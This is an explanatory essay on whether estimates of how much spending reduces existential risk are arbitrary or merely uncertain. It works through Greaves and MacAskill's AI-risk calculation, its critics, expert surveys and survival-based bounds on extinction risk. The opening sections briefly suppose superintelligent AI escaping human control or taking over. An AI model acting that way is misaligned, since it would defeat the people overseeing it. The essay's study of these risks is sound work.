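# Are estimates of existential risk reduction arbitrary or merely highly uncertain?

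## What goes into an estimate of existential risk reduction?

An existential risk is the probability, over a stated period, that humanity goes extinct or suffers an equally permanent loss of its prospects. Proposed causes include engineered pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers both the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the drastic, permanent destruction of its potential. A permanent tyranny could therefore count as an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived under it for a million years. Since no such catastrophe has happened, an estimate of its probability is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1.

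Longtermism, roughly the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, has given these credences practical importance. Longtermists often argue that money does more good when spent on preventing catastrophe than on present needs such as fighting malaria. To argue this, they also need to estimate how much a given sum would lower the risk. A typical claim is that $1 billion would lower it by one in 100,000. Critics reply that nobody could know this and that the number is made up.

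### The structure of the estimate

The estimate starts from the baseline risk, the probability of catastrophe if nobody takes the action in question. It then needs the relative reduction, the share of the baseline risk that the action would remove. Multiplying the two gives the absolute reduction, the fall in the probability itself, and dividing by the cost puts the result on a per-dollar footing:

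absolute reduction per dollar = baseline risk × relative reduction ÷ cost

Ordinary speech often doesn't distinguish relative from absolute reductions. Thorstad points out that a "20% reduction" may mean a fall from 10% to 8% (relative) or from 30% to 10% (absolute). The difference matters more when the baseline risk is small. A relative reduction of 1% takes a 0.1% risk to 0.099%, an absolute fall of 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. Someone who took the 1% for an absolute figure would overstate the effect a thousandfold.

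The period also matters, because the same figure can describe a trivial reduction in risk over one period and an unprecedented one over another. Bostrom argued in 2013 that if the Earth can support 10¹⁶ future lives, lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad shows that this calculation works only if the reduction is in cumulative risk over the whole billion years in which those people would live. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century would have to be below about two in a million, whereas many longtermists put this century's risk at fifteen to twenty percent.

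An estimate of risk reduction doesn't depend on how bad a catastrophe would be or how many people might live in the future. Those quantities matter only when someone needs a common unit to compare actions, such as preventing catastrophe and preventing malaria. The usual method is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A one-in-a-million chance of saving ten million lives has an expected value of ten lives. People who reject that method, or who give little weight to people not yet born, can still accept or dispute the estimate of risk reduction separately. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's much-cited assessment of biosecurity spending combines the same kinds of quantities: expected catastrophes per century, the share of them that a programme would prevent, the life-years at stake and the cost.

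### A worked example

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) set out a calculation of this kind for AI that is short enough to check by hand. (The paper later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025).) They consider a catastrophe involving artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that greatly exceed human performance in virtually every domain. Such systems might take over, or an authoritarian state might use them to entrench its rule permanently.

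Greaves and MacAskill hold that even a highly conservative assessment would give at least a 0.1% chance to an AI-driven catastrophe, as bad as extinction or worse, over the coming century. They also estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avoid the catastrophe in at least 1% of the scenarios where it would otherwise occur. So:

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

That is an absolute reduction of one in 100,000 for $1 billion. A billion dollars is ten million times $100, so each $100 buys an average reduction of 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. Greaves and MacAskill think returns are more likely to diminish than to stay constant as spending grows, in which case the first dollars would achieve more than the average and the last ones less.

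For the comparison, they use three figures for the expected number of future lives. The smallest, 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion), corresponds to humanity staying on Earth, with ten billion lives per century, and lasting a million years, in line with other mammalian species. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper derives the same figure from a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. The middle figure, 10¹⁸, comes from a one-in-a-billion credence that people settle the solar system, which would allow 10²⁷ lives. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, which they consider the minimum on any reasonable view, given some chance that humanity spreads through the galaxy or creates conscious digital beings.

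They use insecticide-treated bednets as the best near-term alternative, and leave out any long-run effects of the nets. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

| Expected future lives | Equivalent lives saved per $100 spent on AI risk | Multiple of the bednet figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1 trillion | 40 trillion |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 1 million | 40 million |
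| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | 100 | 4,000 |

AI spending would still be as cost-effective as bednets if the figure for risk reduction were 4,000 times too high on the restricted estimate, or 40 trillion times too high on the main estimate. On the main estimate, almost any reduction above zero would therefore favor AI spending, so the result depends on the size of the future, when one might have wanted it to depend on evidence about AI spending.

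The margin depends on how one counts the future. Thorstad objects that escaping one danger does not secure the whole future, because other dangers remain. If humanity runs a 20% risk of extinction in every century, the pessimistic value in Thorstad's tables, it can expect only about four more centuries, or some 40 billion lives. A one-in-a-trillion reduction is then worth 0.04 lives, slightly more than $100 of bednets would save. In the journal version, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) concludes that corrections of this sort push the value of mitigation substantially below leading estimates. Longtermists can reply that risk may fall to a permanently low level once the present dangers have passed. Even a 1% credence in the hundred-trillion-life future would bring the figure back up to about one life per $100. None of these changes affects the estimate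 of risk reduction, which remains 10⁻¹².

### What the inputs rest on

The bednet figure rests mostly on measurement. In 2026 the charity evaluator GiveWell approved its largest grant to date, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) puts the expected benefit at 67,000 averted deaths, at a cost of roughly $4,100 each, so the figure of 0.025 lives per $100 still holds. According to *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, the researchers drew on a systematic review of net studies and on hundreds of thousands of household surveys. They also compared child deaths in nearby households on either side of province borders where a net campaign had recently reached only one side.

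This estimate also involves judgement, since malaria's share of child deaths, for example, comes from models based on limited data. But GiveWell also ran a sensitivity analysis, in which the middle half of the results lay between 5.4 and 20.8 times its cost-effectiveness benchmark. The top of that range is about four times the bottom, which is a real uncertainty but a small one compared with those in estimates of existential risk reduction.

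The 0.1% baseline for AI is based indirectly on surveys. Greaves and MacAskill report that experts tend to put the probability of existential catastrophe from superintelligence at 1–10%. They cite a survey of 352 AI researchers and another of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks, both with a median of 5%. To be cautious, they use a tenth of the low end of that range. A larger survey of 2,778 researchers has since found similar medians of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

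The answers behind those medians vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 of the researchers answered the most general version of the question, and that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. So roughly one respondent in twenty, or more, answered zero or close to it, and would presumably reject even 0.1% as too high. The question also set no time limit, whereas Greaves and MacAskill speak of the coming century. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research who may lack skill in forecasting, and they warn against treating the predictions as a reliable guide to the truth. Still, readers can check the baseline against something other than Greaves and MacAskill's own judgment.

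The 1% figure has much less support. Greaves and MacAskill present it as their own estimate, cite no survey or study for it, and acknowledge that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" to guide cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety work. They argue instead that the area is neglected. When they wrote, the only major foundation with a focus on it was spending under $30 million a year on it, so $1 billion would have funded that work for more than three decades. This makes it plausible that extra money would help, but gives little reason to favour 1% over 0.1% or 10%.

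In a 2019 draft of the paper, Greaves and MacAskill asked the reader to suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted grants could reduce the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001%, without splitting the estimate into factors. Two years later they reached the same total by multiplying a baseline and a share. They may have chosen the factors to fit the total, but it is just as possible that they already held a view about the total and later spelled out what it implied. Either way, splitting the estimate was an improvement, because a critic can now accept the 0.1% and dispute the 1%.

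The restricted figure for future lives is extrapolated from observations, such as the lifespans of other species and the size of the present population. The main figure depends on credences about space settlement and digital minds. Greaves and MacAskill argue that there is no known scientific obstacle to either, and that near-certainty that they won't happen would be overconfident. They may well be right, but a small credence in a very large future can then dominate the estimate. A 0.01% credence that humanity fills the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the expected number, whereas a 50% credence that there will be no future people only halves it.

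### Why a risk is not a risk reduction

The surveys inform only one factor in the product, the baseline risk, which is the probability of catastrophe as things stand. Estimating risk reduction also requires comparing what would happen with the spending to what would happen without it, and only one of these will take place. Two people can agree that AI carries a 10% risk and still disagree completely about how much $1 billion would reduce it. One may think that safety depends on solving a few technical problems, and that money would solve them sooner. The other may expect competition between states to decide the outcome whatever researchers discover. Unlike a probability, the reduction might even be negative, if the spending backfired and raised the risk.

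Researchers also can't find the reduction by estimating the risk with and without the intervention and subtracting. The difference in the worked example is 0.001 percentage points, while experts' estimates of the baseline risk alone differ by tens of percentage points. The only practical method is to estimate the share of the risk that the intervention would remove, which is the input with the least evidence to support it.

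Multiplying a best guess for the risk by a best guess for the share of it that spending would remove can give the wrong answer, because the two may be correlated. Suppose someone gives even odds to two views of AI. On the first, the risk is 20% and spending cannot reduce it. On the second, the risk is 0.2% and $1 billion would remove 2% of it. The average risk is 10.1% and the average share is 1%, so their product is about 0.1%. The true expected reduction is half of 0.2% × 2%, or 0.002%, which is about fifty times smaller. Thorstad raises a related complaint against Millett and Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity model, which estimates the risk and the number of future lives separately even though riskier futures hold fewer lives. Greaves and MacAskill's low baseline risk gives some protection against this error, but how much depends on whether their 1% share would still hold in the worlds where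 the risk is greatest.

Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is little objective guidance on the key numbers, though they consider the combinations that would defeat their argument unreasonable. Anyone who accepts 0.1% and 1% must also accept their product, one in 100,000. But the 0.1% is based on a survey with a very wide spread of answers, and the 1% on little besides their own judgement. It is therefore unclear whether the result is evidence of anything or only a record of what two philosophers believed.

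## What makes a number arbitrary rather than uncertain?

A historian who puts the population of ancient Rome at a million could be wrong by a factor of two or more, but nobody thinks it was ten thousand or a billion. That estimate is uncertain, but the evidence still rules out or disfavours some values. An estimate is arbitrary when no evidence or argument favours it over numbers many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) larger or smaller.

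You can't tell from the figure alone whether it is arbitrary or merely uncertain. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, set this beside a remark by AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), 10% can be shorthand inside an AI lab for enormous uncertainty. Someone who uses it that way means something like "a serious chance", and isn't ruling out 3% or 30%.

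The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz as saying that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". But Véliz also suspects that superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions, are closer to the truth than people who give higher figures. If the numbers were wholly arbitrary, there would be no reason to prefer one group's to another's.

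### Invented and measured numbers

Masrani (2020) attacked an early draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, in which a donor called Shivani has $10,000 to give. Spending it on malaria nets saves about three lives. If there will be a quadrillion future lives, as the draft assumes, spending it on making a future world government less repressive does as much expected good as saving 100 lives, and spending it on AI safety does as much as saving 100,000. Masrani objects to comparing these figures because GiveWell's researchers measured the inputs to the first, while Greaves and MacAskill made up the inputs to the other two. Although the arithmetic is the same, Masrani thinks the probabilities represent knowledge in the malaria estimate and only ignorance in the others.

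Masrani also complains that the method gives its users too much freedom. Without data to limit their choices, they can always pick a probability and a number of future lives that together outweigh the good done by any charity. By the same reasoning, someone could invent a class of "super x-risks" with still higher stakes and divert money from ordinary existential risks. For example, Masrani notes that Shivani could have stayed with malaria nets if the draft had assumed only ten trillion future people.

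That is true of the world-government grant, whose estimate would fall from 100 lives to one, but the AI grant would still be worth 1,000 lives. For the AI grant to be worth only three, the future would have to contain about 30 billion people, or the risk reduction would have to be about 35,000 times smaller than originally assumed. Masrani's objection succeeds only if there is no more reason to believe the original figure than one 35,000 times smaller, and the fact that anyone can change the figure doesn't establish that.

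A lack of measurement doesn't make a number arbitrary either. A doctor whose patient has a combination of illnesses that no trial has studied may still have good reason to think a drug's chance of helping is closer to 30% than 0.003%. Masrani argues more radically that there are infinitely many possible futures and no proper way to assign them probabilities, but this argument would also rule out forecasts of next year's malaria deaths. It is still fair to complain that expected value estimates present measured and guessed numbers in the same way, so a reader who sees only the numbers can't tell which are which.

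### No reference class and no theory

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more systematic case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay for the newsletter now called *AI as Normal Technology*. They think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by citing past frequencies, a model or their own judgement, and that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

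Estimating a risk from past frequencies requires a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate a new one. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which is good enough for insurance. For AI risk, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They grant that uniqueness is a matter of degree. A Greek exit from the eurozone would have been unprecedented, but forecasters could compare it with other failed negotiations or forced changes of currency.

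A good model can make up for a lack of observed cases. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that threatened humanity, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such estimates because asteroids are a purely physical system. The course of AI depends on technology and governance, and nobody has a comparable theory of those.

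Some writers have tried to give estimates of existential risk more structure. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen 2026) derives rough probabilities of doom from a taxonomy of ways humanity might survive. This lets two people find the step they disagree on, but somebody still has to choose a probability for each step. In a series that includes *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, one forum writer assigned probabilities to eleven claims and arrived at 37.5%. The writer thought this was far too high and applied discounts for biases and omitted factors, which lowered the estimate to 3.38%. A year later it was 17.42%. The discounts alone had changed the estimate elevenfold, so reporting it to two decimal places is hard to justify.

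That leaves judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the experts answered 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might engage in. Forecasters with a good record on ordinary questions can still greatly overestimate rare events, so track records can't show who is right.

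This is a strong case against treating the medians as measurements, but a weaker case that the numbers are merely made up, because evidence can inform a probability estimate without determining its exact value. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that past breakthroughs and catastrophes offer "qualitative insights". If an insight makes catastrophe seem more or less likely, it is some evidence about the number. They also hold that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Judging whether a policy raises or lowers that risk takes the same sort of judgement they distrust in others.

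### What governments owe their citizens

Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument that doesn't depend on the numbers being arbitrary. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans the open release of AI models must be able to explain why to the people and companies that would have benefited, and they can't inspect an expert's intuition that the risk is 10%. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants the restriction.

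Someone could accept all this and still think the expert's 10% is a sensible credence. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A philanthropist like Shivani, who restricts nobody's freedom by giving money to safety research, needs a reasonable belief but owes the public much less justification. Greaves and MacAskill also apply their argument to how society should spend its money, and there the demand for public justification carries some weight, though less than it does against a ban.

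Some people who work in forecasting reply that officials still make these judgements when they refuse to state numbers. "Negligible" and "not urgent" are also claims about probability, and readers interpret such words very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", without saying how small that is. Numbers also let others see how opinion changes with the news. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion. But that question resolved within months, and forecasters could watch the troops assemble. Numbers may communicate better than adjectives, but that doesn't show that an estimate of extinction risk is well supported.

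Narayanan and Kapoor still deny that anyone has a useful estimate of existential risk from AI, though they take the danger seriously. In 2026 they republished their essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new introduction, they call current estimates no more rigorous than those of 2024. They do not object to quantitative forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on its panel of AI experts. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they agree that people could misuse AI dangerously and that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they want stronger justification for restrictions based on anticipated harm. In Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan counts existential threats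 among the "valid things to worry about" and welcomes research on them.

### Are very low estimates unreasonable?

Greaves and MacAskill anticipated the charge of arbitrariness. They describe it as the objection that reason restricts our credences so little that the case for longtermism is hardly more than an announcement of their own subjective probabilities. They have "some sympathy" with this, but answer that a credence can be unreasonable even when nobody has a watertight argument against it. This is surely right as a general point. Someone who gives even odds to the sun failing to rise tomorrow is unreasonable, even though it may be impossible to refute them from premises they accept.

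They then describe what someone would have to believe for AI spending to lose to bednets. Suppose the expected number of future people is only 10¹⁴, the baseline risk from AI only 0.001%, and the share of that risk which $1 billion would remove also only 0.001%:

10¹⁴ × 0.00001 × 0.00001 = 10,000 lives per $1 billion

Divided by ten million, that is 0.001 lives per $100, against 0.025 for bednets. Greaves and MacAskill consider this combination of beliefs unreasonable.

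The critic doesn't need a combination as extreme as the one in the example, because 0.001 lives is only 1/25 of the break-even point. The table shows less extreme combinations that would be enough for a future of 10¹⁴ lives.

| Baseline risk | Share removed by $1 billion | Equivalent lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.00025% | 0.025 (equal to bednets) |
| 0.001% | 0.025% | 0.025 (equal to bednets) |
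| 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.001 |

Whether Greaves and MacAskill argue that a value is "unreasonable" or merely assert it depends on the input. They argue against a future as small as 10¹⁴ because it requires practically no credence in space settlement or digital minds, though Thorstad's point about recurring dangers favors a smaller estimate. Against a baseline risk of 0.001%, they can cite the surveys, whose medians were thousands of times higher, although a substantial number of AI researchers answered zero. They have no data on the share of risk removed.

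Some argument is still possible. In the second row, for example, the critic accepts a 0.1% baseline and needs the share to be below one in 400,000. The $1 billion would have paid for decades of work in a neglected field. Someone who thought the money had even a one-in-1,000 chance of averting 1% of the catastrophes, and would otherwise achieve nothing, would expect a share of one in 100,000, four times the threshold. So a critic who thinks the money would be wasted has to be extremely confident of it.

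A critic can avoid this by arguing that the money might do harm as well as good. Safety research could, for instance, make AI products more reliable and so speed up the development of dangerous ones. If the harms and benefits roughly cancel, the expected share can be tiny or negative without anyone being overconfident. Greaves and MacAskill respond that it would be "overly pessimistic" to insist that success is no more likely than a counterproductive result. They may be right, but here they only assert it. They acknowledge that the issue is contentious and say that better estimates of these quantities are a particularly important research topic.

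### Four tests

Intelligence agencies face a similar problem when an analyst reports a 30% chance of an attack. The figure might come from intercepted orders or from a hunch. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser separate the probability of an event from analytic confidence, which is how much the estimate should be trusted. They distinguish how sound the evidence is, how wide a range of opinion is reasonable, and how far new information would shift the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor judge that AI forecasts do badly on the first two. These three criteria, plus the agreement of independent methods, give four practical tests for arbitrariness.

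**Does evidence exclude any values?** This question matters most because if the evidence excludes no values, any number chosen is arbitrary by definition. Evidence can exclude some values without supporting a precise estimate. Humanity's survival for over 200,000 years is hard to reconcile with a 1% annual chance of extinction from natural causes, though it is consistent with many smaller figures. For the share of AI risk that $1 billion would remove, 100% is not credible, and the argument above counts against shares very close to zero unless spending might backfire. The remaining values span several orders of magnitude.

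One way to tell whether an estimate is arbitrary is to ask whether the person who made it can name in advance an observation that would raise or lower it. This is more revealing than checking whether new evidence changes the estimate, because an estimate can stay the same for opposite reasons. After 10,000 tosses of a coin, ten more will barely change anyone's estimate of its bias because there is already so much evidence, but a number with no connection to evidence won't change either.

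Suppose a sceptic puts extinction from AI at one in a million and a pessimist puts it at 10%, and both say they would worry more after an AI-enabled cyberattack that blacked out the United States for a day. Extinction preceded by such an attack can't be more probable than extinction. So after the attack, each person's probability of extinction can be at most their earlier probability divided by the probability they had given the attack. If the sceptic had given the attack 1%, the limit is one in 10,000. If the pessimist had given it 80%, the limit is 12.5%. This connects their views on extinction to something they can observe, although consistency alone won't show which of them is right.

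Harford describes a project that uses such connections. In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, AI forecasters predict losses caused by AI on many scales, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the probability of the largest loss below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Whether the smaller losses occur may be evidence about how likely the larger ones are. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, few participants changed their minds, even though they were offered money to persuade others. Their estimates may have been insensitive to evidence, or they may have heard little new evidence.

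**Do independent methods roughly agree?** Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three methods to estimate the chance that a pandemic causes extinction within a century. Their results ranged from one in 600,000 to one in 50, a 12,000-fold spread. Greaves and MacAskill set aside the method with the highest result as flawed and averaged the others to get about one in 22,000. When results vary this much, the average depends heavily on which methods one keeps. Agreement can also mislead if the methods share a source. The two surveys that Greaves and MacAskill cite for the AI baseline had the same median, but the respondents may have read the same books. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that later forecasters anchor on published medians, so estimates could converge without any new evidence.

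**How wide is the range of reasonable opinion?** The range of all opinion is easy to find but less useful, since it includes people who have barely thought about the question. Deciding whose opinion is reasonable can easily become circular, though, if each side dismisses the other's numbers because of who gave them. A partial remedy is to look at people who have had to confront opposing arguments. After months of this in the tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates still ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of about 50.

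Arbitrariness comes in degrees, so an estimate can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. A country that makes 18 the age of adulthood could as well have chosen 17 or 19, but it could not sensibly have chosen 4 or 60, so its choice is arbitrary only within a range. The same is true of the 0.1% baseline for AI, though the range is wider. There is little reason to prefer it to 0.3%, but surveys and arguments give some reason to prefer it to one in a billion. The 1% share is closer to being completely arbitrary, since the lower end of its range depends on a disputed judgement about whether spending might backfire. Multiplying the baseline by the share widens the range further. If the reasonable baselines span a factor of 100 and the reasonable shares a factor of 1,000, their products can span a factor of 100,000.

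### Can the same evidence support different credences?

Anyone who speaks of a reasonable range takes a side in a philosophical dispute. According to the uniqueness thesis, a given body of evidence supports exactly one rational credence in any claim. Permissivists hold that it can support several, so two people with the same evidence could assign 1% and 10% to the same catastrophe and both be fully rational.

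The disagreement matters most where evidence is thin. On the standard Bayesian account, people start with a prior credence and update it on evidence. Suppose one person starts at 10% and another at 0.01%, and both learn something ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The first should move to about 53% and the second to about 0.1%. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, but their credences still differ by a factor of about 500. Enough evidence would bring them together, but we may not get enough about an unprecedented catastrophe.

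The philosopher Roger White has objected to permissivism that if 1% and 10% were both rational estimates, one could just as well take a pill that induced belief in one of them at random. A belief acquired that way hardly seems rational. Permissivists can answer that people have different standards for weighing evidence, and that someone who takes the pill ignores their own. One person may give great weight to the fact that more capable species have often displaced less capable ones, and another to the long record of failed predictions of doom, without either making a logical mistake.

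If any consistent set of credences is rational, as extreme permissivism holds, then the arbitrariness objection succeeds. Greaves and MacAskill must reject extreme permissivism, but they don't need uniqueness, the view that only one credence is rational. They can allow many rational credences as long as AI spending beats bednets on all of them. Uniqueness wouldn't help them, because people who can't work out the correct credence would still have to consider a range of candidates. Either way, the argument depends on how low the range can reasonably go.

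## What can be learned about a catastrophe that has never happened?

How low an estimate can reasonably go depends on the evidence against higher ones. Since humanity has never gone extinct, that evidence consists of facts that constrain the probability of extinction indirectly. Some of these constraints nearly rule out a whole range of values, while others barely change a credence.

### Surviving for 200,000 years

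The strongest constraint comes from the fact that humanity is still here. Suppose the probability of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, volcanoes and disease, is the same number *m* every year. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − *m*. The chance of surviving *T* years in a row is 1 − *m* multiplied by itself *T* times, which for small *m* is very nearly

e^(−mT)

where e is about 2.718. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 200,000 years. If the annual risk were 1 in 10,000, *mT* would be 20 and the chance of lasting this long about 2 × 10⁻⁹, or two in a billion. If the risk were 1 in a million, the chance would be about 0.82. Our survival is therefore some 400 million times more probable on the lower rate. Even someone who began by thinking the higher rate a thousand times more likely should end up thinking it about 400,000 times less likely.

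Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this reasoning to set limits on natural extinction risk. Their baseline was a rate of 1 in 100 million a year, at which humanity would almost certainly have survived this long. At a rate of 1 in 14,000, survival would have been a million times less probable, so they treat anything higher as practically excluded. At 1 in 87,000, it would have been only ten times less probable, and they claim modest confidence that the true rate is lower. The two limits correspond to extinction risks of about 0.7% and 0.1% per century. A factor of ten isn't decisive, so someone with good independent reasons to expect a rate somewhat above 1 in 87,000 needn't abandon that estimate.

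They also get a stricter limit of 1 in 870,000 by counting from the emergence of the genus *Homo* two million years ago. But several species of the genus, including the Neanderthals, died out in that time. The longer record shows only that some human lineage survived, not that any one species was that safe.

All these figures are upper limits. We can't use the record to distinguish an annual risk of 1 in a million from 1 in a billion, because humanity was likely to survive either. To check these limits, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues looked at other species. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record, and fossil-based estimates for mammals run up to 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence. These figures suggest a risk of roughly one in a million a year, though humans are more numerous and more widespread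 than most mammals. Greaves and MacAskill base their million-year lifespan for humanity on the same comparison, but add that humanity could last much longer because modern technology protects people from dangers that killed other species.

We can learn almost nothing about new dangers from the same formula. Nuclear weapons appeared 81 years ago. If they had carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction every year, the chance of surviving until now would have been about 0.922. At 1 in a million, it would have been 0.9999. The second figure is only about 1.08 times the first, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely in 1945 should now give the higher one a probability of 48%. These rates correspond to roughly 10% and 0.01% per century, which covers most of the range people disagree about. Our survival is evidence against very high rates, since an annual risk of 2.8% would have made it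 ten times less probable than a risk near zero. But we would need about 2,300 years without a catastrophe to have equally strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 1,000.

The limit on natural risk still helps a little where modern conditions have made an old danger worse, as air travel could by spreading a disease that would once have stayed local. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that anyone who puts extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 a year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the risk at least 14 times, or 870 times on the strictest limit. A critic can dispute those multiples. Nuclear war has no such natural baseline. They note that President Kennedy put the odds of war during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand ended in extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious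 limit for all natural causes. But the one in a thousand is an assumption, and we can't use the survival record to check whether it is too high or too low.

### Can survivors trust the record?

A species can study its past only if it has survived, so its history will show survival whether it was safe or merely lucky. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes histories like ours a poor guide to the worst dangers.

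Ćirković and colleagues give an example in which a gigantic volcanic eruption has an even chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a one-in-ten chance of surviving it. Half of all possible histories have no eruption, and another 5% have an eruption that people survive. Observers exist only in those 55%, so one observer in eleven finds an eruption in the past. Anyone who took one in eleven as the true chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as the eruption becomes deadlier, and they conclude that history should give us no confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

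Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that this bias could exist and try to measure it. They suppose that a species needs time to develop science before it can study its own past, and they model that delay in four ways. If science can arise by chance at any time, the bias is small, raising their limits by less than a factor of two however slow the process usually is. This is because species facing a high risk seldom last long. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and science typically takes a million years. The few species that develop science before dying out will mostly have done so within about 1,000 years, so the past they look back on will be much shorter than ours.

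This reply fails if science always takes a fixed time to develop, say 200,000 years. Every scientific species would then have a long survival record, however high the risk, so the record would carry no information about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a rigid timetable implausible. If the annual risk were 1 in 10,000, humanity's chance of surviving that long would have been two in a billion, and developing science early would have to have been even less likely. They also cite archaeological evidence that some communities in Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Toolmaking is not science, but the variation suggests that development had no fixed schedule.

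Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that any correction is needed. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack, because the researcher would have found living centenarians even if the diet were dangerous. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence that the diet is safe. Thomas thinks our position is closer to the second case. A Martian watching Earth from outside would treat 200,000 years of human survival as evidence of a low risk, and a human who knows the same facts should draw the same conclusion.

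Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat it as given that humans became observers before going extinct, and ask what the length of the record adds. Thomas objects that becoming observers is evidence of a low risk, because a species in great danger would probably have died out first. The full evidence is that humans have survived for 200,000 years and have developed science by now. Its probability is e^(−mT) multiplied by the chance that a species which survives that long has developed science. That chance is the same for every value of *m*, so it drops out when we compare rates, and the original limits still hold. The 5.5-fold error disappears in a similar way. Survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than the true chance would suggest, but their survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and over a long record the two effects cancel.

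Thomas's argument depends on a disputed point about what people should believe before they know who they are or whether they exist. Some philosophers think that one's own existence is evidence about how many observers there are, which would complicate the comparison with the Martian. But the dispute makes little difference to the estimate of natural risk. Unless science develops on a nearly fixed timetable, the limits are either correct or too low by less than a factor of two.

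### From small events to large ones

Smaller disasters of the same kind can also constrain the risk of a large one. This works best for asteroids, where even Narayanan and Kapoor accept the extrapolation. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of the objects whose orbits come near the Earth's, estimates that 830 of them, give or take 60, are wider than 1 kilometre, and 30,000, give or take 3,000, are wider than 100 metres. Compared with estimates from 2011, the first figure is about 15% lower and the second about 50% higher. Most of the remaining error comes from uncertainty about how much light asteroids reflect, since a faint point in a telescope may be a small bright object or a large dark one.

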